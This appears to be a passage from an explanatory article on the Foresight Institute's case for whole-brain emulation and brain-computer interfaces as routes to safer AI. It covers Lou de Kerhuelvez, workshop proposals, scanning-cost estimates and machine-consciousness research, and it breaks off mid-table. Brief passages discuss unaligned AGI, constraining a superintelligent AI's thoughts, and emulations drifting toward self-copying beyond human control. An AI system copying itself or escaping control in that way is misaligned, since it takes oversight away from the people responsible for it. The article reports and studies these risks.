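# Lou de Kerhuelvez and the Foresight Institute's case for neurotechnology and whole-brain emulation as routes to safer AI

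## Who Lou de Kerhuelvez is and what they have said about AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI want a human mind copied into a computer before anyone builds a powerful mind from scratch. They reason that nobody has a reliable way to give a machine human values, but a faithful copy of a person would presumably already have that person's values. If the copy came first, humanity would have something capable and recognizably human on its side when less humanlike machines followed.

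The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit that supports ambitious science and technology through prizes, fellowships, grants and meetings. Since 2023 it has promoted whole-brain emulation, or copying brains in software, as a route to safer AI, along with work on devices that connect brains to computers. Lou de Kerhuelvez, who often goes by Lou de K, was a program director there, spoke in public about the risks of AI, and now helps to run an institute that aims to build conscious machines. There is little evidence that Lou de K also championed whole-brain emulation.

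### The idea and its vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. This is hard partly because people cannot write down everything they care about, and partly because a system that learns to score well on some measure may end up pursuing only that measure.

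Whole-brain emulation (WBE) would avoid the need to write this down. An emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by the Oxford philosophers Sandberg and Bostrom, gives the standard account, in which researchers scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer large enough to hold it. One product of the scan would be a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make the model run, researchers would also need to know how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change as the brain learns.

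Scientists do not agree on how closely an emulation must match the original brain, according to a researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain research center at MIT. The researcher thought serious work on emulation could be very valuable to neuroscience, but feared that people might hand over their health or their agency to a digital model that was not really them. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the institute who wants to build digital brains of small animals, thinks the most promising path begins with the nervous system of a small worm, which is still far from emulating a human.

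The distance explains the interest in a simpler substitute, the lo-fi emulation. Engineers train this kind of model on behavior and brain recordings until it acts like a given brain, without copying the brain's detailed structure, so they don't need a complete scan. But the case for trusting an emulation rests on its having the same inner workings as a person, and a lo-fi emulation has only learned to give similar outputs. It might closely match the original person in familiar situations but behave differently in one that the training data never covered.

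Emulation is one aim within neurotechnology, the wider set of tools that record, map or alter the activity of a nervous system. Another is the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that passes signals between a living brain and a computer without copying the person. Supporters of BCIs hope that people who can exchange information with machines more quickly will be better able to understand and direct them.

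Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Emulation counts as protective only if it arrives before dangerous AI and the research behind it doesn't speed that AI up. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true human emulation would be a great help, because it could raise its own intelligence and then somehow stop AGI from killing everyone. But it argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad", because AI developers could use what researchers had learned about the brain long before anyone had a working emulation of a person. The likely result of half-finished research is neuromorphic AI, which borrows design principles from the brain without copying any particular person's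 brain or values.

### From network states to machine consciousness

De Kerhuelvez came to these questions from governance and community organizing. In an undated staff profile, the Foresight Institute credited them with hosting Vision Weekend Europe, one of its regular gatherings, and a Paris workshop on decentralized science ("DeSci"), a movement to fund, share and publish research through online networks, often with blockchain tools, instead of relying on universities, state funders and journals. They also promoted Existential Hope, Foresight's effort to get people thinking about good futures as well as disasters. At Vision Weekend France in 2022, they gave a talk that Foresight lists as "The Foresight Institute 2.0".

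When Foresight wrote the staff profile, de Kerhuelvez was a doctoral candidate studying what Foresight calls "Network Sovereignties", new forms of political organization that grow out of online networks. One is the network state, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's proposal that an online community should organize itself, acquire land and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. The legal scholar Primavera De Filippi helped develop an alternative called "coordi-nations", communities that share resources and govern themselves across borders without trying to become states. De Kerhuelvez was putting some of these ideas into practice through Embassy Network and Feÿtopia, two projects in communal living and self-government.

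By December 2023 they were a program director at Foresight, according to Live Forever Club's *Transvision Utrecht 2024*, a conference listing on a longevity website. In a first-person profile on Foresight Institute's site, *Lou Viquerat de Kerhuelvez*, they describe themself as an "avid salonnière" who creates "spaces where people can meet and scheme to create better futures", and they name three main projects. One is Feÿtopia, a commune of "thinkers and builders" that occupies a French château from January to May each year, where they handle governance, coordination and conflict. Another is Shift Grants, a funding program they started with the organization Edge City. The third is the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), a nonprofit that studies consciousness as a kind of computation.

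Brain emulation and BCIs are not among the three. The profile is undated and too short to cover everything, but it is de Kerhuelvez's own account of what they mainly work on, and the project in it that concerns minds is about creating new minds.

### The talk in Utrecht and the podcast

Their best-documented public statement on AI is a talk, "AGI Alignment: Challenges and Hope", which they gave at the TransVision conference in Utrecht on 20 or 21 January 2024. TransVision is a long-running meeting on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The French Association for Transhumanism and London Futurists, a discussion group, organized the 2024 edition. The speakers also included Sandberg and Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the emulation nonprofit Carboncopies. Brain emulation therefore had well-known advocates at the conference,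 but their presence isn't evidence that de Kerhuelvez's talk covered it.

David Wood, who chairs London Futurists, thought the talk "marvellous" and invited them onto the group's podcast. London Futurists released the conversation, which runs for about 35 minutes, on 22 March 2024 as "AGI alignment: the case for hope, with Lou de K". The podcast's feed has no transcript of it. In a three-sentence description, London Futurists wrote that de Kerhuelvez would review some ideas from the talk and explore their consequences, but did not name the ideas.

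The titles therefore show that de Kerhuelvez saw both serious difficulties in aligning AGI and reasons for hope, but they do not specify the difficulties or the reasons. The description does not mention brains, emulation or BCIs.

What the description does have is a reading list. It covers a good deal of the alignment debate as it stood in early 2024:

- a long academic survey of alignment research, and the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to set out principles for its model Claude
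- the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so that greater intelligence brings no guarantee of better values
- an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people who want different things
- the "Shoggoth" meme, in which a language model is a tentacled monster wearing a smiley-face mask
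- a lecture by the AI researcher Joscha Bach on whether AI can become conscious
- material on decentralized science, network states and coordi-nations

A link in show notes is not an endorsement, and hosts often add links themselves. This list is therefore not enough to attribute a philosophy to de Kerhuelvez, such as the view that decentralized institutions are the answer to multi-multi alignment. No item is devoted to brain emulation. The closest is a popular essay on superintelligence by the blogger Tim Urban, which includes copying the brain among several ways of reaching AGI. The podcast discussed preserving and uploading human brains a week later, with the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth as the guest.

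### Building a conscious machine instead of copying a brain

De Kerhuelvez next went to CIMC, which Bach had presented at Foresight's Vision Weekend US in 2024. Foresight Institute's *Joscha Bach* has a recording of the lecture. CIMC launched on 30 May, evidently in 2025, since Hikari Sorensen joined at the launch and has been a researcher there since April of that year, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Hikari Sorensen*. In May 2026, Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* described Bach as leading on vision and direction and de Kerhuelvez as managing programs. Both sat on the board.

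The institute's central claim is the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis. As Deep Tech Week states it, a general computing machine with sufficient resources can be conscious if it organizes itself to have "second-order perception that increases global coherence". The claim is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. If that role is a computation, silicon can perform it as well as neurons can.

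CIMC's *Foundational White Paper*, published in 2026, describes several parts of the pattern that is supposed to make up consciousness. Second-order perception is perceiving that one is perceiving. A camera with recognition software registers a cup, while a person also registers, in the same moment, that they are seeing it. Coherence maximization means getting a mind's many partial interpretations to agree. For example, when a film plays with its sound coming from a loudspeaker at the side of the room, the brain resolves the conflict between the voice and the moving lips on the screen by placing the voice in the mouth. On CIMC's account, consciousness acts somewhat like a conductor, finding such conflicts and turning attention to them. Finally, the pattern has to develop through self-organization, growing as the system learns rather than being programmed piece by piece.

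CIMC's method is to build systems and look inside them. They want to describe consciousness formally, implement it and test it, without relying on behavior alone. Behavior is weak evidence in language models because they learn from enormous amounts of text by people describing their experiences, so a model can describe experience convincingly whether or not it has any. CIMC discuss the limitations of these models in the white paper and are exploring other designs. One is neural cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that each update from their neighbors by a learned rule. Large patterns can emerge in these grids without central control.

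In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, CIMC researcher Stephen Fitz (2025) set out an early plan for experiments. He proposed placing many learning systems in a simulated, self-organizing world and studying whether they come to form a collective model of themselves. He assumes that consciousness emerges from collections of communicating parts. If a self-model appeared, that would be a finding about how such models arise. It would not show that anything in the simulation was having an experience, because the step from the functional pattern to consciousness is the hypothesis itself.

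Some prominent scientists reject that step. The neuroscientist Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argued that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and that trying to create conscious AI is a bad idea in any case. Later that year Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi wrote in *Nature* that silicon-based AI "is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it gets. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, replied that they define intelligence too broadly. They count the performance of any function as intelligence, so every capacity that cognitive science could measure in a machine counts as intelligence rather than consciousness. On that definition, CIMC's experiments could never find evidence of consciousness. Fleming is equally critical of people who are sure that today's AI is already conscious.

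CIMC's program and brain emulation share the premise that a computer can do what matters in a brain, but their engineering requirements are nearly opposite. Emulation needs an extremely detailed scan but little theory, because a faithful copy of the parts should reproduce the mind even if nobody understands why. CIMC need a correct theory but no scan. The safety argument for emulation is that the copy inherits a person's values. A machine built from a general theory of consciousness has no person to inherit values from, so it might be conscious and still want things that no human wants. In their summary of the white paper, CIMC treat the ethics mainly as a question of what follows from creating systems that may or may not be conscious, which is a different problem from keeping AI aligned with human interests.

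Seth's objection is also a bigger problem for CIMC's project than for emulation. If only living things can be conscious, CIMC's project fails at its main aim. An emulation might still act as its original would have even if it felt nothing, and the safety argument depends on how it acts.

### Which events they organized

De Kerhuelvez has stayed connected with Foresight. On 11 September 2026, they and Bach co-hosted CIMC's *Computational Consciousness*, a one-day meeting at Foresight's AI center in Berlin, with three others, one of them on Foresight's staff. The meeting was about consciousness in computers, so it belongs with their CIMC work.

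Their link to Foresight's neurotechnology events is looser. De Kerhuelvez's job included hosting the European Vision Weekend, so they may well have helped plan the program for Vision Weekend France in 2023, which included a neurotechnology panel on the prospects for brain emulation. However, the panelists in Foresight Institute Radio's *Vision Weekend France* are Sandberg, Bradley Love, Robin Hanson and Brett Kagan. Niamh Peren, the institute's chief of innovation and strategy, presented its emulation work in Devcon's *Neurons to Networks* (2024), a talk at the November 2024 conference for Ethereum blockchain developers.

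The most important event for the case for emulation was a two-day workshop near Oxford in May 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) names Allison Duettmann of Foresight and Sandberg as the workshop's chairs and does not list de Kerhuelvez as a participant.

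## The 2023 workshop on whole-brain emulation near Oxford

The workshop took place in Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023. The Foresight Institute invited thirty researchers from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety, who gave short talks and then split into groups to draft projects. Foresight thought nobody had comprehensively evaluated brain emulation since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, and that recent progress in AI made it a good time to evaluate it again.

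### The roadmap and the meetings before the workshop

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap after an earlier Oxford workshop, in May 2007. A central assumption, which they called scale separation, was that the brain has a level of detail below which a simplified summary will do. A program can emulate an old computer, for example, by keeping track of its bits without simulating the electric currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. If the brain has no such level, they wrote, emulation is infeasible.

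The computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on where the cut-off lies. Most people at the 2007 workshop guessed that it lay between a network of spiking neurons, which tracks when each neuron fires and how strong its connections are, and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside small compartments of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the spiking network would need about 10¹⁸ calculations a second and the chemical model about 10²⁵, ten million times as many. They expected human emulations to be possible before mid-century if it was enough to model each cell's electrical behavior, a level of detail between the two.

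Their reasons for wanting emulation were scientific, economic, philosophical and personal (a backup copy of oneself), but did not include AI safety. They still expected emulation and AI to affect each other, since powerful AI could speed up neuroscience, and an efficient simulation of the cortex's learning rules might work as a general learning system.

The safety case got more attention at Foresight's Vision Weekend in France in November 2022, where de Kerhuelvez also gave a talk. People there thought that neurotechnology for alignment deserved a closer look, and 16 researchers met for two hours in January 2023 to provide one. Thiergart (2023), in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, listed the six kinds of approach they came up with:

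- BCIs that extract human knowledge for AI systems to learn from
- neurotechnology that makes people more capable
- research on how humans form values
- "cyborgism", which interleaves human and machine thinking
- whole-brain emulation
- BCIs that turn people's reactions into a reward signal for training AI

Participants ranked the approaches by feasibility, speed and effect on alignment. Nobody joined the group for ranking cost, so the organizers quickly did that themselves. The approaches participants expected to help most were also the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. They agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain approaches, and Thiergart recommended exploring many ideas before putting a lot of money into one. Before the Oxfordshire meeting, Foresight also held an online seminar on emulation and AGI, called the *Neurotech Special*.

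### Foresight's argument and its three conditions

The argument starts from the claim that a software mind copied from a human brain would be aligned with humans simply because it came from one. People had generally assumed that emulation was a long way off, while their guesses about when AGI would arrive varied widely. Then many of them came to expect AGI sooner. If AGI is on course to arrive before emulation and may be unaligned, speeding up emulation could mean that aligned software minds exist first, and their presence might reduce the danger.

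The Foresight Institute attached three conditions to this strategy:

1. AGI is not extremely close.
2. A concerted effort can speed up emulation significantly.
3. The speed-up does not bring other risks or ethical problems.

The first two conditions depend on each other, because emulation, sped up as far as money and talent allow, has to arrive before AGI. If emulation would take thirty years at the normal pace, researchers would have to work more than three times as fast to beat an AGI that is ten years away, and more than six times as fast if it is five years away. So the shorter AGI timelines that made the idea urgent also made it less likely to work. Thiergart told the workshop that she had cut her own estimate for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five, and in an informal survey the participants tended to think short timelines plausible.

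On the third condition, Foresight acknowledged an old worry that the neuroscience behind emulation might advance AI without helping safety. This is the main argument that such research does net harm. Foresight noted that people had never reached a consensus on it.

The list also leaves out the condition that aligned emulations must be able to do something about the risk from AGI, since their existence alone doesn't reduce it. Participants suggested that emulations might help solve the alignment problem or give humans a competitive edge over AGI. Both would require emulations that work well and run fast, which is more than a first successful copy would provide.

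### How quickly anyone could scan a human brain

Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome was the most optimistic speaker. McIntyre thought a human upload might be possible within five years. Scanning the brain's fine anatomy, including every synapse (the junctions where neurons pass signals), would by McIntyre's estimate take a year and cost less than $100 million. McIntyre reasoned partly that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, had learned the structure of language from examples and might learn the brain's structure the same way. McIntyre wanted to try simpler brains first.

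Three people who attended the workshop, Collins, Huffman and Koene, later published calculations that make the scanning estimate look far too low. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the time that $100 million of microscopes would need to image a human brain. The fastest electron microscopes, which image brain tissue in extremely thin slices, would take 1,667 years. For light-sheet microscopes, researchers first enlarge the tissue by soaking it in a gel that swells in water, and then light up one thin plane at a time with a laser. The $100 million would buy 333 of these microscopes, which would need 34 years, so finishing in one year would take about $3.4 billion of them.

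Even that is a best case, because Collins and colleagues assumed several techniques would work together at a scale nobody had tried. They also estimated that storing the raw images of a human brain would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices, though they cited a method that had compressed such images up to 128-fold. McIntyre may have had a faster method in mind, but the gap is large.

A mouse brain is about 2,400 times smaller than a human brain, and the same $100 million of light-sheet microscopes could image one in roughly five days. This estimate assumes somebody finds a good way to cut up the swollen tissue, and it excludes tracing the neurons through the images, which software could not yet do without human correction.

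David Dalrymple of Oxford University assumed that advanced AI was ten years away and asked what kind of uploading would be possible by then. He rejected electron microscopy with the usual fatty-membrane stains and "neural dust", tiny implants that communicate by ultrasound. He preferred expanding the tissue and adding fluorescent antibodies, which bind to particular molecules and could show which receptors are at each synapse. Electron microscopes show shapes well but are hard to combine with such labels.

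Dalrymple's plan also covered the step after scanning, because a scan is a still picture and a model has to predict what each cell would do next. He proposed to experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and to use AI to infer a cell's missing properties from its image. He was hopeful about this, though he expected trouble with tracing the long fibers between neurons and with moving so much data.

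Logan Collins of Washington University in St. Louis proposed to image expanded tissue with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense beams. He estimated that one purpose-built beamline could image a human brain in about a year. (Foresight's summary of the talk also gives a figure of 10 seconds for a human brain, which must be a slip. Ten seconds per cubic millimeter would come to about 140 days, so that may be what he meant.)

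The one-year estimate may assume a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons reliably. Collins discussed expanding the tissue fourfold and imaging it in cubes 300 nanometers wide, which correspond to 75 nanometers in the original brain. In the later comparison, he and his colleagues assumed that reliable tracing would require cubes smaller than 18 nanometers. That would mean imaging about 72 times as many cubes, so if the one-year estimate was for the coarser setting, the finer scan would take a single beamline about seventy years. Collins did say at the workshop that tracing might require more optimization and longer imaging. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulations, thought that the age of emulations might begin "in the next century".

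### What a map of the synapses leaves out

Two speakers doubted that a perfect connectome would be enough. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, complained that the earlier talks had ignored glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons. He said they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Glial cells contribute to the brain's computation and change their structure over time, though they were long thought only to support neurons. Jolivet said nobody had good computational models of what they do.

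In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom had rated it "possible" that an emulation would need glia, and thought that including them would be a minor problem. They expected storage needs to grow at least tenfold but calculation to grow much less, because glia signal far more slowly than neurons. That answers the worry about computing power but not Jolivet's main point, because a faster computer doesn't help if nobody knows what to program into it.

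Barry Bentley, a bioengineering researcher, raised a similar problem about signals that travel outside synapses. His evidence came from *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons and a fully mapped connectome. When researchers recorded the activity of its whole nervous system, only about 1% of the neuron pairs with correlated activity had a synapse between them. Most receptors for the worm's signaling chemicals were also on cells with no synapse from the cells that release those chemicals.

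The 1% figure is weaker evidence against relying on a connectome than it seems, because two neurons can be active together when a third drives both or when a signal passes through several synapses, and a connectome would capture both cases. The receptors are stronger evidence, because they suggest that chemicals drift between cells that the wiring diagram shows as unconnected. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need to model this drift. If so, a scan must record where particular molecules are as well as the shapes of the cells, which is a reason to favor Dalrymple's antibodies over a purely structural scan.

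### What emulation costs, and whom it might hurt

Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that an emulation must cost no more than an AGI that can do the same work. He divided the cost of emulation into scanning, imaging and running costs, and compared the imaging cost with the cost of training an AGI. His argument is an objection to relying on emulations to compete with AGI, because employers would have little reason to use emulations if they cost more. The objection is weaker if the plan needs only a few emulations to do alignment research, and somebody who wants emulation for safety might pay for the first one even at a loss.

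Robert Long, a philosopher then at the Center for AI Safety, talked about what people might owe the emulations. He called emulation an easy case in the debate over AI welfare, because a copy of a human brain is so similar to a human that it makes sense to treat it as conscious and as having interests that matter morally. (Seth, who thinks that consciousness probably depends on life, would not find the case so easy.)

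If Long is right, Foresight's third condition is demanding. The first attempts at emulation will probably go wrong, and a faulty copy of a person might suffer. The copies that work would be people used as a safety measure. That could lead to the world Hanson forecasts, in which emulations are free of hunger and disease, but most are copies of the most productive humans and work long hours for subsistence wages. Participants worried about failed uploads, mistreatment and security breaches, and called for standards for recognizing sentience in emulations.

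### The proposals and prizes

On the second day the groups presented their projects and everyone voted. The top three won $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, enough to plan a project but not to carry out most of them. In order of votes, the proposals were:

| Project | Estimated budget | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of imaging methods (won $3,000) | $5,000 to $50,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| Emulating the simplest possible set of neurons (won $2,000) | $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or just under $1 million plus building costs | Perhaps a year to a proof of concept |
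| BCI experiments for alignment (won $1,000) | Under $1 million per experiment | Under 6 months for the first round |
| "Neural pretty-printer" | $750,000 | 6 months |
| Search for the simplest organism worth uploading | About $50,000 | 6 months |
| Lo-fi mouse upload | About $10 million | None given |
| Recovering function from damaged artificial networks | None given | 1 to 6 months or more |
| Brain model that includes glia | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a complete model |

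Several groups wanted to check reconstructions against a known answer, as Sandberg and Bostrom had recommended in 2008. Nobody knows the true settings of a real brain, so it is hard to tell whether a model has the right ones. The pretty-printer would turn an artificial neural network, whose connections are all known, into a realistic picture of neurons and synapses. Researchers could then run their reconstruction software on the picture and check whether it recovered the original network. The project on damaged networks would delete parts of an artificial network, to mimic a poor scan, and test how much of its function machine learning could restore. Both projects seem sensible because they could show what a scan has to capture before anyone pays for one.

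The $2,000 project applied the same idea to living cells. The group would emulate a very simple neural system, measure how good the emulation was, fix what was missing and move on to a more complicated one. They also wanted to verify that the emulation had captured a memory.

The lo-fi mouse project was the most ambitious. The group would record video and audio of a mouse throughout its life, train a model to behave like it, and compare the two on tasks the mouse had never seen. Such tasks are a good test because lo-fi models are most likely to go wrong on them. The group would then scan the mouse's connectome to check that the model was functionally equivalent.

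The scan is hard to fit within the budget. Collins and colleagues later estimated that mapping a mouse connectome with electron microscopes would cost at least several hundred million dollars. Light-sheet imaging could be cheap enough if researchers developed the missing techniques for cutting and tracing the tissue. The project won nothing in 2023, but Foresight returned to lo-fi mice a year later, when it announced a $1 million prize.

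### Choosing among BCI experiments

The group behind the third-place plan included Sumner Norman, a BCI researcher at Caltech, and Judd Rosenblatt of the software company AE Studio, with Dalrymple as an adviser. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* (2023) lists some of their proposed experiments, including using BCIs to increase people's abilities and training a model on brain data so that it could stand in for human judges when developers align an AI.

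A third idea used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. If engineers trained one on human brain activity and passed a superintelligent AI's thoughts through it, the AI might be unable to represent anything a human brain could not. Even then, human-like thoughts would not guarantee good behavior, because humans can think about deceit and murder.

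With many untested ideas and little money, the group treated the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds, who must decide when to try a new machine and when to stay with a good one. The group proposed to use an upper-confidence-bound rule. In the standard version, every option gets one trial, and after that the next trial goes to the option with the highest score:

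score = average success so far + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of trials across all options, n is the number of trials of this option, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for an option with few trials and shrinks as its trials add up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after 12 trials approach A has succeeded in 4 of its 10 and approach B has failed in both of its 2. A scores 0.40 + 0.70, or about 1.10. B scores 0 + 1.58, or about 1.58, so B gets the next trial despite its record. If B keeps failing, it gets three trials in a row before A's score is higher again.

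The group claimed that this rule "would maximize the probability of overall success", but in general it doesn't. The standard rule limits the total shortfall compared with picking the best option every time. That is a good goal when every trial has its own payoff, as when a website chooses which advertisement to show. In research, a failed experiment uses up time and money, but the main goal is to have something that works at the end.

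The example shows how the two goals can conflict. Suppose there is money for only one more trial, and only a success in that trial counts. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of success is now 5 in 12 for A and 1 in 4 for B, but the rule still picks B. The formula doesn't account for a deadline, which is a serious omission in a plan whose purpose is to get results before AGI arrives.

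The rule is also hard to apply in practice. It needs repeated trials with comparable scores, and it isn't obvious how to score a BCI experiment for its contribution to alignment. It also requires each result before the next trial can be chosen. Twelve six-month experiments would take six years that way, while the group wanted to run its experiments in parallel. The group's broader idea of trying many cheap things first and then narrowing down is reasonable and doesn't depend on the formula.

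### What became of the projects

The first-place project very probably led to the comparison by Collins, Huffman and Koene. The paper's subject closely matches the proposed survey, and all three were at the workshop. The link is an inference, because they thanked Sandberg for helpful discussions but did not mention a grant from Foresight. The paper came out in *Cell Reports Methods* in 2025, and the emulation nonprofit Carboncopies posted it on its site for the new roadmap. Collins, Huffman and Koene thought that a human connectome might be feasible in 25 to 50 years with light-sheet microscopes, but only if the technology kept improving. They recommended exploring X-ray methods before anyone made an enormous investment.

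It is less clear what came of the other two grants. The second-place group was to spend its $2,000 on writing a full experimental specification. Koene later developed the Brain Emulation Challenge, in which Carboncopies generates synthetic brains with known wiring and lets researchers test their reconstruction methods on them. The challenge resembles the second-place project, but that resemblance is the only evidence of a connection.

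The BCI group was to use its $1,000 to build a "tech tree", a map of current and expected BCI capabilities and how each might reduce the risk from AI. It is unclear whether they finished it. Two people from the group, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng, co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a broader look at what AI safety could learn from the brain.

The participants had also agreed to update the 2008 roadmap, and Foresight hoped to publish the new version at its 2024 workshop, but it wasn't ready. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reported that the people working on it expected at the time to need a few more months. Carboncopies have since been releasing it in sections and describe the whole as still in progress.

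A different team finished first. Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman began the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) in November 2024 and published the final version in January 2026. Zanichelli was among their collaborators, and Foresight was one of three funders. The 175-page report covers brain recording, connectomics and modeling in five species, from the worm to the human. The team estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. Sandberg called the report the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he had seen.

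## Later workshops and grants for neurotechnology

The four panelists at Vision Weekend France later in 2023 thought better tools were making brain emulation more plausible, and singled out expansion microscopy, which swells tissue before imaging it. But mapping a brain was proving harder than expected. According to Foresight Institute Radio, they concluded that researchers needed to reach smaller milestones before thinking about what emulation might eventually do.

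That is sensible advice for scientists, but it is awkward for the safety argument, which depends on having a working human emulation before AGI arrives. Each earlier milestone takes time, and AI developers might learn something useful from it. Over the next three years, Foresight looked at more kinds of neurotechnology, including some that don't require emulation, and funded research on several of them.

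### Four routes to alignment at the Berkeley workshop

Foresight held its next workshop in Berkeley, California, on 21 and 22 May 2024, chaired by Duettmann and Sandberg. More than sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders came, about twice as many as the year before. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) gives much the same rationale as in 2023, but now sets out four routes to alignment, only two of which involve emulation.

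The original idea was detailed or "hi-fi" emulation, a faithful copy of a human brain that keeps the person's values. One example participants gave was a "singleton", a single agent with no serious rival. In that case, the outcome would depend heavily on whose brain was copied.

Daniel Berger of Harvard described how his group and Google had reconstructed one cubic millimeter of human cortex, containing about 50,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The work produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. A human brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so scanning a whole one at the same rate would produce about 1.7 trillion gigabytes. For a piece this small, the work after imaging took longer than the imaging itself. The team acquired the sample in 2014 and imaged it within a year, but posted a first version of the paper only in 2021. Even with a perfect map, researchers would still face what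 Koene called the translation challenge, turning the map into a model that runs.

Supporters of lo-fi emulation had a different safety argument. They wanted human-like minds built with the methods AI developers already use, because developers could then modify them easily, and they thought this might be feasible even if AGI came soon. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record the brain activity and behavior of freely moving rodents and train a model on the recordings to predict what the animal and its brain do next, much as a language model is trained on text to predict the next word. Patrick Mineault, another speaker, thought there might already be nearly enough data for such training. He equated a million hours of neural recordings with a trillion tokens, the small units that language models process, or about 280 tokens per second of recording.

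The risks participants listed included a lack of data, unreliable behavior in unfamiliar situations and deliberate abuse. The ease of modifying a human-like mind also weakens the argument, because anyone who can do so can change the mind's values too.

The BCI route would improve the humans instead of the AI, since smarter people would have a better chance of solving alignment. E.J. Chichilnisky of Stanford discussed implants that would restore sight by stimulating surviving cells in the retina, and he considered existing ones ineffective. The retina has many types of cell, which send different signals to different parts of the brain, and a good implant would have to reproduce that variety. If engineers can't yet send natural signals from the eye, an implant that makes somebody better at alignment research is probably a long way off.

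Rao called BCIs an expensive, slow and risky route to alignment. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned that even people connected directly to AI might be in danger, because they could struggle to keep up with it.

The group working on this route also considered editing embryos for higher intelligence. They thought it would cost less than $100 million and take under five years to reach the birth of a baby, but a child born in 2029 would not start a research career until about 2050.

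Supporters of the prosocial route want to understand what makes people care about each other and build something similar into AI, without copying a brain or connecting to one. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio presented an experiment inspired by attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's proposal that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses the same machinery to model other people's. De Lucena's team trained neural networks to model themselves and consistently found that the networks became simpler across a range of tasks. The team hopes that simpler agents will be easier for other agents to predict, which might help them cooperate, but the link between simplicity and cooperation is still a guess.

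This route could also produce a machine that recognizes what people feel without caring about it, as a con artist does. The working group therefore proposed to test for empathy directly, with a benchmark covering many agents and situations. It would combine de Lucena's approach with "vulnerable" agents, which must keep their internal state in balance much as an animal must keep warm and fed. The group would also try to give these agents a strong aversion to harming humans.

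### Whether an emulation would keep its values

Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a successful emulation should start with the same values as a biological human, but she was concerned about whether it would keep them. She drew on evolutionary theory, in which a replicator is anything that gets copied, and natural selection favors the replicators that leave the most copies. An emulation would be far easier to copy than a person because it is software.

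Values can drift in this way even if no individual changes its mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two emulations, one eager to copy itself and one reluctant. If the eager kind doubles in number every month and the reluctant kind grows by half, then after a year there are 4,096 eager emulations and about 130 reluctant ones, so the eager kind has grown from half of the population to 97%. Selection would have little effect at first on identical copies of one person, but the copies would grow apart as they had different experiences or as their operators edited them.

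Avramidou did not think the drift had to be bad. Its direction depends on the environment, which people can shape. For example, if the owners of the computers gave more running time to emulations that cooperated with humans, cooperation would spread, and humans would benefit as a side effect. She wanted researchers to consider which incentives would lead emulations to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate.

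Her argument seems right, and it weakens the claim that a mind is aligned simply because it came from a human. The remedy is only partial, since somebody would have to keep control of the computers and the copying after the emulations became numerous and capable. That is close to the problem of controlling AGI, which emulation was supposed to avoid. A project that ran only a few emulations and banned copying would face less risk from selection, but it would get much less work out of them.

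### Comparing costs and choosing projects

Juan Benet, the founder of the technology company Protocol Labs, discussed what neurotechnology would need to help with AI safety. He expected transformative brain-computer interfaces within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was building the experimental systems for imaging, modeling and simulating brains. He also wanted laboratories across the field to share data quickly and test ideas at scale. He looked to the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project as examples, though both had far more money than brain emulation has ever had.

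The comparison of the four routes came from the participants. After three rounds of talks they voted on the approaches and split into groups, which produced these estimates:

| Route | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed human emulation | $2 billion to $4 billion | About 10 years of research, and about 5 to build the first emulation |
| Lo-fi emulation of a mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
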